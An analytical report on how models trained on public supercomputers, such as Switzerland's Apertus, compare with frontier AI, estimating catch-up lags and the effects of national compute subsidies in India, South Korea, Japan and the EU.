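Private companies have built computing capacity much faster than governments. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 Epoch AI study of 500 machines, found that the public sector's share of their total performance fell from 60% in 2019 to 20% in 2025. It also found that public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7. If both rates held for another year, the public share would be about 14% in 2026.

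The TOP500 ranking of supercomputers can make public machines look stronger against private AI clusters than they are, because it measures high-precision arithmetic of the kind used in scientific simulations and most AI companies don't enter their clusters. JUPITER came fifth in November 2026, according to the EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The leading AI machine in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had around 200,000 chips and cost about $7 billion in hardware. Solstice, the largest public machine now planned, would have half as many chips, but each Blackwell is more than twice as fast as an H100, so it would roughly match the largest private machine of early 2025.

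## How close have models trained on public supercomputers come to the frontier?

Apertus is the best-documented large language model trained on a public supercomputer. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters in September 2025. Training the larger one took more compute than training some Chinese models that came within months of the frontier, but on a standard test of knowledge it scored about as well as the best models of late 2022.

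### Six million GPU-hours on Alps

Both sizes trained on 15 trillion tokens, which for the larger one comes to 6.3×10^24 FLOP. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, put its cost at over 6 million GPU-hours. The run took about three months and used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 GH200 chips in Alps, the CSCS machine. At full scale each chip processed about 723 tokens a second, so its useful speed was:

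6 × (7×10^10) × 723 ≈ 3.0×10^14 operations per second

That is 31% of the chip's peak. At 40% utilization the run would have needed only 4.4 million GPU-hours.

Getting to 31% took a lot of repair work, mostly on low-level system software. Alps serves many sciences at once, and other users' jobs slowed the shared storage that held the training data, so the engineers moved the data to faster flash drives. When the network was busy, short control messages got stuck behind bulk traffic, a problem the engineers traced to a communication library and fixed. Nodes kept crashing because the Linux version approved for Alps still had a bug for which a fix had been public since 2022. The operating system also left cached files in the GPUs' memory, which sometimes left too little room for the model.

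Many of these faults would hardly matter on a small cluster. When the team later tried reinforcement learning, two programs on the same node sometimes picked the same network port, which stopped the job. The chance of this was about 0.6% at small scale, but Coles and colleagues report 78% on 256 nodes. That is close to the 79% expected if each node has a 0.6% chance of a collision (1 − 0.994^256).

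Software didn't cause all of the delays. A storm interrupted the lake-water cooling system, and other high-priority jobs also needed the machine. But training on 15 trillion tokens at 723 tokens per second per GPU takes 5.8 million GPU-hours, so if the 6 million figure includes restarts and slow stretches, they wasted little of the total. The faults seem to have wasted engineers' time more than compute.

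### How the public models scored

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026) compares the models with their contemporaries. The 70-billion-parameter version averaged 52% in maths, against 69% for both Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In coding it averaged 60%, against about 85% for the other two. It came closer on cultural knowledge, with 62% against Llama's 70% and Qwen's 67%.

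Apertus did much better against other European public projects. The smaller Apertus model averaged 40% in maths, compared with 24% for Germany's Teuken, 17% for Spain's Salamandra and 11% for Italy's Minerva, which all have about 7 billion parameters.

The first big public model was BLOOM. BigScience, a collaboration of about 1,000 volunteer researchers, trained it in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French state supercomputer, using roughly a million GPU-hours. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters and used slightly more compute than OpenAI's GPT-3, but it came out two years later and scored a little worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25%.

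The compute figures in the table are estimates based on parameter and token counts. The last column gives the first frontier model to pass the same MMLU score, or a rough equivalent for the Japanese model.

| Model | Machine | Released | Training FLOP | MMLU | Frontier model first at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Jean Zay, France | July 2022 | 3.9×10^23 | 39% | GPT-3, May 2020 |
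| LLM-jp-3 172B | Cloud chips paid for by Japan's government | December 2024 | 2.2×10^24 | No comparable score | GPT-3.5, November 2022 (Japanese tests) |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | Alps, Switzerland | September 2025 | 6.3×10^24 | 70% | Flan-PaLM, October 2022 |
| EuroLLM-22B | MareNostrum 5, Spain | Late 2025 | 5×10^23 | 69% | PaLM, April 2022 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Alps, Switzerland | July 2026 | 7.3×10^24 | 77% | GPT-4, March 2023 |

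The Apertus and EuroLLM scores come from *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). Developers run MMLU in slightly different ways, which can change a score by several points and the estimated lag behind the frontier by several months. The choice of test affects the estimate even more. On AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, Apertus 1.5 70B solved 28% of the problems when allowed to reason before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview was probably the first model to exceed that score, in September 2024, so Apertus 1.5 appears to be less than two years behind on this test.

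EuroLLM-22B, from a European consortium, nearly tied with Apertus 1.0 on MMLU using about a twelfth of the compute. This is one sign that Apertus used its compute less efficiently than it could have.

Public supercomputers aren't inherently worse for training models. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit in Seattle, trained its first 7-billion-parameter OLMo model once on LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland, and once on commercial chips, and the two versions scored almost the same.

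### Apertus 1.5 and the plan for 2.0

The team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. It trained the existing models further, on about 2 trillion more tokens for the larger one and 4 trillion for the smaller. The new models accept images and audio, handle documents four times as long, and have an optional "thinking" mode in which they reason before answering. The team also used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which it hadn't done for version 1.0.

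The extra pretraining of the larger model took about 1.8 million GPU-hours, based on the running times that Xu and colleagues list, and added around 15% to the model's total FLOP. With thinking turned off, the model's score still rose from 28% to 53% on the MATH benchmark and from 65% to 88% on an instruction-following test. It remained well behind Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, which scored 79% on MATH with less than half as many parameters.

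In the announcement by CSCS (2026), project co-lead Imanol Schlag says that Apertus is meant to be trustworthy and transparent, not to compete with private frontier models, though he does want to narrow the gap with the best open-weight models. In his May 2026 talk, *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, he promised an Apertus 2.0 later that year that would be up to ten times as large but no more expensive to run.

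If all 700 billion parameters were active on every token, training on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3×10^25 FLOP. At the first run's efficiency, training would take every GH200 chip in Alps nearly eight months. The promise about running costs suggests a mixture of experts instead.

### Similar compute, very different results

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart. The table shows ECI scores alongside Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The score for Apertus is my own rough estimate.

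| Model | Released | Training FLOP | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 126 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 7.9×10^24 | 123 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.8×10^24 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3×10^24 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5×10^24 | 140 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
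| Apertus 1.0 70B | September 2025 | 6.3×10^24 | Probably below 128 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2×10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8×10^24 | 148 |

The estimate for Apertus is based on Llama 3.3 70B, which has an ECI of 128 and beat Apertus 1.0 on nearly every test that Xu and colleagues ran. Schlag himself compares Apertus to the Llama 3 family. Each ECI is uncertain by several points, but Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is probably more than 20 points ahead of Apertus, even though it was trained with slightly less compute. It also scored about the same as Grok 4, which may have used more than 80 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5.

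Kimi K2.5 came out four months after Apertus and could draw on newer methods, but that can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek-V3 was available before the main Apertus run began in March 2025, used about half as much compute as Apertus, and was almost certainly the better model.

### Why Apertus got less from its compute

Data restrictions are the most obvious possible explanation. The Apertus team removed web pages whose owners had opted out of AI training, including those who opted out after the pages were collected. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of tokens in other languages, which seems too little to matter much. Filtering the fine-tuning data by license may have hurt more. In an experiment with the smaller model, it lowered the average score over 13 tests from 46.6% to 43.5%. Nearly all of the drop was on MMLU, while the score on school maths problems rose slightly.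 License filtering could therefore explain some of the gap on MMLU but not the weak maths.

Apertus's multilingual aim doesn't explain much either. About 40% of its training data was in languages other than English, which leaves around 9 trillion English tokens. AI2's OLMo 3.1 32B was trained on only about 6 trillion tokens in total, with about a fifth of Apertus's compute, yet it scored 80% on MMLU. Its developers published their data too. The multilingual training did add an ability that the usual benchmarks don't measure. Human judges scored the smaller Apertus 1.5 at 77% for translating German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, and EuroLLM-22B at 3.5%.

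Architecture is probably part of the explanation. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 are mixtures of experts, so they can store far more in their parameters for the same compute per token than Apertus, which uses every parameter on every token.

The larger model's training may also have gone slightly wrong. It took almost nine times as much compute as the smaller model's, but before fine-tuning the larger model averaged only 44.4% on factual knowledge, compared with 43.8% for the smaller one. Xu and colleagues now think the larger model's learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters, was likely too low. They say this to explain why the model learned little from images and audio, but a low learning rate could also have limited what it learned from text.

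Failed runs used little compute by comparison. The team had to throw away its first attempt at training the smaller Apertus 1.5 because the learning rate was too high and the scripts had silently left out much of the best English text, maths and code. If that attempt ran as long as its replacement, it used about 45,000 GPU-hours.

The best evidence points to post-training, meaning the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. K2-V2, a fully open model from a university in Abu Dhabi, offers a nearly controlled comparison with Apertus 1.5. It also has 70 billion parameters, and training it took about 5×10^24 FLOP. Before post-training, the two models' average scores were within about two points of each other, both on factual knowledge and on reasoning, maths and code. After post-training, K2 Think V2, the reasoning version of K2-V2, solved 85% of the AIME 2024 problems,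 compared with 28% for Apertus 1.5.

DeepSeek's models show the same thing. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 mainly through reinforcement learning, and R1 took about 6% more compute than V3 and scored 7 points higher on the ECI. The Apertus team had trouble just getting the reinforcement learning software to run. Coles and colleagues say that the software had seen little use on large scientific machines and that building one working version could take 8 to 10 hours.

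The problem may have been inexperience. The team seems to have had enough people, since the paper by Hernández-Cano and colleagues lists about 100. The text data for Apertus 1.5 was spread across people's personal folders with no complete list, so the scripts missed some of it. Automatic cleaning of the storage system then deleted part of the processed data, which the team had to regenerate. A company that has trained a dozen models has presumably made such mistakes already.

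### Was compute the limit?

More chips for the final training run would probably not have fixed Apertus 1.0's shortcomings. Moonshot and DeepSeek trained much more capable models with less compute, and Apertus 1.5 improved a lot with 15% more compute.

The final run is only part of the compute needed to develop a good model, though. Developers choose the data mixture, learning rate and reinforcement-learning methods by running experiments, and OpenAI probably used most of its 2024 research compute on these and on unreleased models. The FLOP figures for Kimi and DeepSeek exclude their experiments, as well as the compute used to train any stronger model whose answers went into the training data. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of using such answers. A public project with enough GPU-hours for one big run but few for experiments could be short of compute even if its final run is as large as Moonshot's.

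In one clear case, the Apertus 1.5 team ran short of compute. They stopped training the larger model before using all the image and audio data, because they needed the chips for the next Apertus model. Xu and colleagues give this as another reason the larger model was hardly better than the smaller one at images and audio.

The result is reassuring about whether Apertus spreads dangerous capabilities, but less so about large grants. Xu and colleagues say that the main defense against misuse of Apertus is its limited capability, not its training to refuse. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, the larger Apertus 1.5 scored 56% before post-training. Qwen3.5 27B, which anyone could already download, scored 70%, so an attacker would have little reason to choose Apertus.

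But some public grants already provide more compute than the final training run of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used. Sarvam AI's grant of 18 million GPU-hours would yield about four times as much at 40% utilization. With such a grant, a recipient with Moonshot's skills and data could probably train a model near the frontier.

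## How long does it take a public allocation to catch up with a frontier model?

A public grant too small to match today's best model may be large enough to match that model in a year or two, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute and chips get cheaper. For example, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

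### Why the leaders usually meet a danger first

In Pilz and colleagues' model, the number of operations a developer can buy depends on its budget and the price of chips, and the performance it gets from those operations depends on its methods. When chips or methods improve, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys a better model (the performance effect), and this applies to the largest budgets too.

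Suppose there are three developers: a large company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a smaller company, and an academic. At first none of them can train a model with a particular dangerous ability, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. The large company can after one round of improvements, the smaller company can after another, and eventually the academic can too. By then the large company's newest model is far more capable and may have other dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before. The leaders therefore usually encounter a new danger first, and everyone else reaches it later.

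A public grant lets its recipient catch up with a frontier model sooner. An academic with 6 million GPU-hours temporarily has as much compute as a smaller company.

Leading companies have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their methods secret, both of which extend their lead. On tasks where useful performance has a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, others can catch up once the leaders reach it.

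Some dangerous abilities may also need very little compute. Pilz and colleagues estimate that an early version of AlphaFold took only 10^20 FLOP, about a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. That is roughly 70 H100-hours at 40% utilization. EuroHPC's entry-level grant of 5,000 GPU-hours would cover it at least 20 times over. For narrow biological tools like this, a public allocation may not lag at all.

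### Calculating the lag

For general-purpose models, one can estimate the lag from three numbers: the compute used to train the frontier model, the compute in the allocation, and the yearly gain in efficiency. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a model that takes F operations today will take F ÷ g^t operations in t years. An allocation of A operations is enough once the requirement has fallen to A:

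F ÷ g^t = A, so t = ln(F ÷ A) ÷ ln(g)

The larger Apertus model took 6.3×10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6×10^25, or 10.5 times as much. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the lag is:

ln(10.5) ÷ ln(6) = 2.35 ÷ 1.79 ≈ 1.3 years

At threefold a year, the lag is 2.1 years. If the frontier run used 5×10^26 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's equally speculative figure for Grok 4, the lag is 2.4 years at the faster rate and 4.0 years at the slower one.

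The table gives the lag in years for three grant sizes. The first number in each cell is the lag if yearly gains are sixfold, and the second is the lag if they are threefold.

| Allocation | Frontier run of 6.6×10^25 | Frontier run of 10^26 | Frontier run of 5×10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 H100-hours (7×10^22 FLOP) | 3.8–6.2 | 4.1–6.6 | 5.0–8.1 |
| A model the size of Apertus 70B (6.3×10^24) | 1.3–2.1 | 1.5–2.5 | 2.4–4.0 |
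| Sarvam AI's grant (2.5×10^25) | 0.5–0.9 | 0.8–1.3 | 1.7–2.7 |

The smaller figure is the better guide because a follower has to match the leader's results rather than its spending, and GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4.

Large differences in compute make fairly modest differences in catch-up time. The Apertus-sized allocation is 90 times as large as the 50,000-hour grant, but at sixfold annual gains it catches up only two and a half years sooner.

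By the same formula, a subsidy that multiplies a recipient's compute by n lets the recipient train a given model ln(n) ÷ ln(g) years sooner. A voucher that pays half the bill can at most double the recipient's compute, which saves five to eight months. A tenfold increase saves 1.3 to 2.1 years.

The lag estimates omit two factors that roughly cancel out. First, grants may grow. If they grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, as public computing capacity did between 2019 and 2025, the lag behind GPT-5 would fall to between 1.0 and 1.4 years. Second, once enough compute is available, training a model and preparing it for release takes more time, which was about half a year for Apertus.

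### How fast do methods improve?

The yearly gain is the least certain number in the formula. The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who used results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute and the quality of its methods:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

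Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is how good the developer's methods and data are. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because Meta used the same recipe throughout each generation. The average k was 0.168. The calculated value of b for the frontier models rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

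Ho and colleagues give a very wide range around that estimate, from 1 (no gain) to 50 times a year. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold yearly gain, and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one. At 50 times a year, the Apertus-sized allocation would catch up with GPT-5 in about seven months, but with no gain it would never catch up. The threefold rate in the table is close to the estimate for 2012 to 2023 from an earlier study, also led by Ho.

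A single rate may also be wrong for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models (1.6 to 29 million parameters) to see which past improvements had saved compute and at what scale. Most of the improvements they tested saved less than half the compute. The exception was the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a low level of performance, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level.

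Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training runs of 2023 and attributed 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. Both changes help more at larger scales, so the researchers conclude that better methods have helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little.

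If newer methods also work best at large scale, the rate at the frontier overstates what a small grant can achieve. This should matter less for national models, which are perhaps a tenth the size of a frontier run. I would also be cautious about the result for small grants, because the experiments were tiny, covered no methods from after 2023, and left out reinforcement learning. Even a grant of 50,000 GPU-hours provides more than the 1.3×10^22 FLOP that the study used for a typical notable model of 2023, so anyone with such a grant can get the older gains.

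The same research found that estimates of yearly efficiency gains depend on the baseline, which matters for forecasts. Compared with an LSTM, transformers seem more efficient the larger they get, and the apparent gain for mixtures of experts is about 63% a year. But a mixture of experts is about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at any size, so against that baseline the yearly gain is zero. A public project that already uses transformers already has the gain from switching to them, so a forecast of its progress shouldn't count that gain again.

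### Anthropic's low compute figures

The lag seems shorter given Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took under 10^26 operations. According to backslashN, the figure includes reinforcement learning, and Kaplan added that many of the models used considerably less. If one of them took 3×10^25 FLOP, the formula puts an Apertus-sized allocation only 0.9 to 1.4 years behind it.

But Anthropic may have needed so little compute because it has methods that other developers don't. A public project without those methods would need more compute than Anthropic used. If they take d years to leak out or for others to rediscover, the lag becomes:

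t = d + ln(F ÷ A) ÷ ln(g)

Some evidence suggests that secret methods matter. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed from the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Kaplan's figure implies a shorter lag from compute, but the lag from secrecy could therefore be longer than outsiders think.

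### What has happened in practice

The formula works poorly for individual developers. Kimi K2.5 took 5.8×10^24 FLOP to train, so if efficiency improved sixfold a year, Moonshot should have needed about 1.4 years to match GPT-5. It released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5, and the model scored two points lower, a difference within the margin of error. Better methods alone could explain this only if efficiency improved about 170-fold a year.

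By the formula, a team with the compute used for Apertus 1.5 could have matched GPT-4 within 7 to 12 months, but Apertus 1.5 passed GPT-4's score on MMLU only after 40 months.

Most measurements of the capability lag compare the best open-weight model with earlier closed ones. Epoch AI did this with its capabilities index in October 2025 and repeated the comparison in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimated the lag in hacking ability.

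| What the comparison covers | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 to 4 months |
| Epoch AI's index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Hacking tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Benchmarks with private questions, 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

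Some of the variation comes from the definition of catching up. Epoch AI treats an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the 2026 lag would be six months instead of four. Lags for individual models also vary widely around the average. By Epoch AI's count, DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch GPT-4, but Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model on release.

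The measured lag also depends on the test. Developers can tune their models to benchmarks whose questions are public, and Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers do this more, which would explain why the lag is longer on private questions. But part of that difference may be measurement error, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes the models perform worse. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also warn against using one set of benchmarks for all models, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was written.

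All of these measurements start when a company releases its closed model. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. If so, the time between a leader first reaching a capability and others matching it is longer than the table shows.

Even so, the measured lags are mostly shorter than the formula's. One reason is that they track only the best open-weight developer at any given time, leaving out the many slower ones. Another is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers and so benefits from the compute used to train that model without paying for it. The sixfold rate doesn't include this effect because Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of yearly gains.

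When followers distill leading models, their speed depends on the leaders' speed. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would too, because they would have weaker models to distill and worse methods to steal. A public project can also distill a stronger open-weight model if the license and the project's data rules allow it.

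### Which delay matters for misuse?

A developer who gets the same number of FLOP each year can fall further behind the frontier and still eventually reach every dangerous capability, because better methods keep raising what that compute can produce. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, those methods add about 0.3 units a year, while the frontier rises by about 0.55. The developer's lag therefore grows by 1 − 0.3 ÷ 0.55 years, or between five and six months, every year.

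For misuse, when an attacker can get a good enough model usually matters more than how far that model lags behind the best one. A person trying to make a toxin doesn't need a model that can also prove theorems. In hacking, the lag also matters, because defenders can use the best models to find and fix flaws before attackers with weaker models find them.

A lag of the same number of months also means a larger gap in capability than it used to. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Defenders with access to the newest models therefore gain more from a four-month lead, but dangerous capabilities also reach everyone sooner.

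How much a public scheme adds to the spread of dangerous capabilities depends on whether its models arrive before open-weight ones. Suppose a closed model trained with 6.6×10^25 FLOP gains a new hacking ability in January. At the current lag, an open-weight model would have it by about August. Under the sixfold assumption, a public project's 6.3×10^24 FLOP wouldn't be enough to match it until about May of the following year, and the project would then need several months to make the model. By then, attackers would have been able to download a model with the same ability for around a year, so the public model would add little.

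That argument depends on companies continuing to publish strong models. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If the main open-weight developers stopped publishing, people would keep the models they had downloaded, but a public project might be the first to release anything better. The one- or two-year lag from the formula would then matter much more than the three to ten months in the table.

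Pilz and colleagues describe the time between a leader discovering a harmful capability and malicious people getting it as a critical period for defense. To use this time, the leader has to notice the capability and tell someone about it. It may not notice, because some abilities become apparent only after many people have used a model. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments require developers to test for such capabilities and set up ways for them to share what they find.

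The delay helps more against some dangers than others. Six months is enough time to repair many software flaws, though some owners will be slow to install the repairs. If a company also gives defenders a model three months before releasing it, they have nine months. In biology the same delay may achieve little, because even an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to restrict the spread of capabilities that favor attackers this strongly. Refusing a voucher that would have doubled a developer's compute could add five to eight months of delay, provided nobody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

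## Have subsidies created capable developers that would not otherwise exist?

South Korea, India, Japan and the European Union run programs that aim to produce national AI developers. If a program creates a company that can train strong models and publish the weights, the effect on risk could outlast the grant. So far these programs seem mostly to have helped existing organizations train much larger models sooner than they could have alone.

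| Developer | Subsidized compute (FLOP) | What it had made before | Likely effect of the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI, India | 2.5×10^25 promised | An altered version of a French model | Got it training large models from scratch much sooner |
| Motif, South Korea | Up to 1.1×10^25 | Small models | Let it train a large model much sooner |
| LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, South Korea | About 2.5×10^25 each in 2026 | Models of around 30 billion parameters | Sped up growth they probably wanted anyway |
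| LLM-jp, Japan | About 2×10^24 | A 13-billion-parameter model | Let a research group train a far larger model |
| EUROPA, European Union | 0.7 to 1.2×10^25 | Models of up to 355 billion parameters | Helped pay for work its leader could mostly fund itself |

### India

Sarvam is the best candidate for a developer that owes its existence to public compute. Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded it in 2023, and its earlier language model was based on Mistral Small. The company then trained two models from scratch on chips from the government's IndiaAI Mission, as it describes in Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. Both are mixtures of experts. The larger has about 10 billion active parameters and trained on 12 trillion tokens:

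6 × 10^10 × (1.2×10^13) = 7.2×10^23 FLOP

The smaller took about 2.3×10^23. Together the two pretraining runs used about 4% of the compute that the government had promised Sarvam.

At $2 per GPU-hour, the compute in the full grant would have cost about $36 million, which was most of the money Sarvam had raised by the end of 2023. Sarvam could have paid for the two pretraining runs, which would have cost less than $2 million. But it would have struggled to also pay for a large program of experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and the subsidy probably made the difference there.

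Sarvam may not have received all the GPU-hours the government promised it, though. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) gives a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours for the 237 projects, about half of what Sarvam was promised, but that total may leave out the developers of national models.

Private investment in Sarvam followed the public support, which the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) values at 2.47 billion rupees, or about $27 million. In June 2026 the company raised $234 million of a planned $300 million. ThePrint's *Built in India, served in India* (2026) reports that it intends to spend 30 to 50% of the round on compute, which would be several times the subsidy. The government also expects a stake of 1 to 2%, according to the Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.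 That stake would be worth $15 to $30 million at the company's $1.5 billion valuation, so India may get its money back.

Sarvam published both models' weights under a permissive license. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gives the larger model 18 points on the company's Intelligence Index. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is about the same size and came out the year before, scored 33. Sarvam's own results show a much smaller gap on a coding benchmark, where its model scored 71.7% and gpt-oss-120b scored 72.3%. But on a hard test of using a computer's command line, which is close to what hacking requires, Sarvam's model scored 1.5%, while Z.ai's similarly sized GLM-4.5-Air scored 20.5%.

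In November 2026 Sarvam drew criticism for offering its customers Chinese open-weight models. It replied that this service runs on GPUs bought with private money, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). The episode suggests that some Indian customers want stronger models than the subsidy has produced.

### South Korea

South Korea's science ministry runs its program as a knockout competition. It began in June 2025 with five teams and a target of at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. In January 2026 the ministry dropped two teams, including the internet company Naver's, and later admitted the startup Motif Technologies. In August it dropped Motif and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage.

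The ministry supplied around 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and promised about 1,000 for the second, as Lee reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). An official put the cost of renting the second batch at 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team for six months, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. These chip counts are probably per team, because the price would be nearly $7 per GPU-hour if each team gets 1,000 chips, but an implausibly high $20 or more if three teams share them. At 40% utilization, a B200 performs about 3.2×10^18 FLOP an hour, so a team that stayed in the program all year would get roughly 2.5×10^25 FLOP.

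Motif had the least time with the public chips but made the highest-scoring model. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The ministry ranked it tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. Some of the nine models above it were probably Chinese models that anyone could download. Motif lost because the judges also considered usability. When critics suggested that a team had tuned its model to the benchmark, the ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorization.

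The larger companies would probably have built big models eventually. SK Telecom's entries grew from 519 billion parameters to 688 billion between rounds. Lim Woo-hyung, who co-leads LG AI Research, called a large increase in model size a strategic necessity for competing with global companies, as 안 and 서 (2026) report in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*. A conglomerate that believes this can buy its own chips, but it's harder to see how Motif, with its small research staff, could have obtained $30 million worth of compute every six months without a subsidy.

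The three surviving teams published the weights of their first-round models. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the science minister now wants to bring them closer to the open-weight models used worldwide. So even the government seems to accept that the teams' models are behind the best ones available for download.

### Japan

Japan's economy ministry launched GENIAC in February 2024 to help companies and universities pay for cloud computing. Most of the early recipients could already train models. Preferred Networks, for example, had built its own supercomputers years earlier. Its subsidiary used GENIAC to train PLaMo-100B on about 2 trillion tokens, which took about 1.2×10^24 FLOP, and published the weights for non-commercial use.

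LLM-jp, a research group at the National Institute of Informatics, had less money of its own. With government support, its models grew from 13 billion parameters to 172 billion. The larger model very likely would not exist without the subsidy, and LLM-jp published its weights. But the model only matched GPT-3.5 on Japanese tests, and by the time LLM-jp released it, people could already download Qwen2.5-72B.

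### EUROPA

In February 2026 the European Commission and EuroHPC opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a contest with a prize of up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. The single winner would train a general-purpose model with at least 400 billion parameters. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) says the model should outperform the state of the art on a range of tasks.

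The entry rules made the contest unlikely to create a new developer. A private company under EU control had to lead each bid, and applicants had to show that they had already developed models with more than 100 billion parameters, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). They also had to agree to publish the weights.

On June 19 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn that also includes two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organization. Uljan Sharka founded Domyn in 2016 as iGenius to sell AI to banks and other regulated businesses. Domyn's earlier models include Colosseum-355B and the 263-billion-parameter Domyn-Large, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*.

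The value of the prize in FLOP depends on what counts as EuroHPC's capacity. A year of JUPITER is about 3×10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization, and 2.5% of that is 7.5×10^24. LUMI has about 11,900 AI chips, Leonardo 13,800 and MareNostrum 5 4,500, which together add around 1.7×10^26 a year. So for all four machines:

0.025 × (4.7×10^26) ≈ 1.2×10^25 FLOP

Using JUPITER's headline speed here would overstate the prize about fourfold. The Decoder reports that speed as over 90 "AI exaflops", which counts low-precision arithmetic under ideal conditions.

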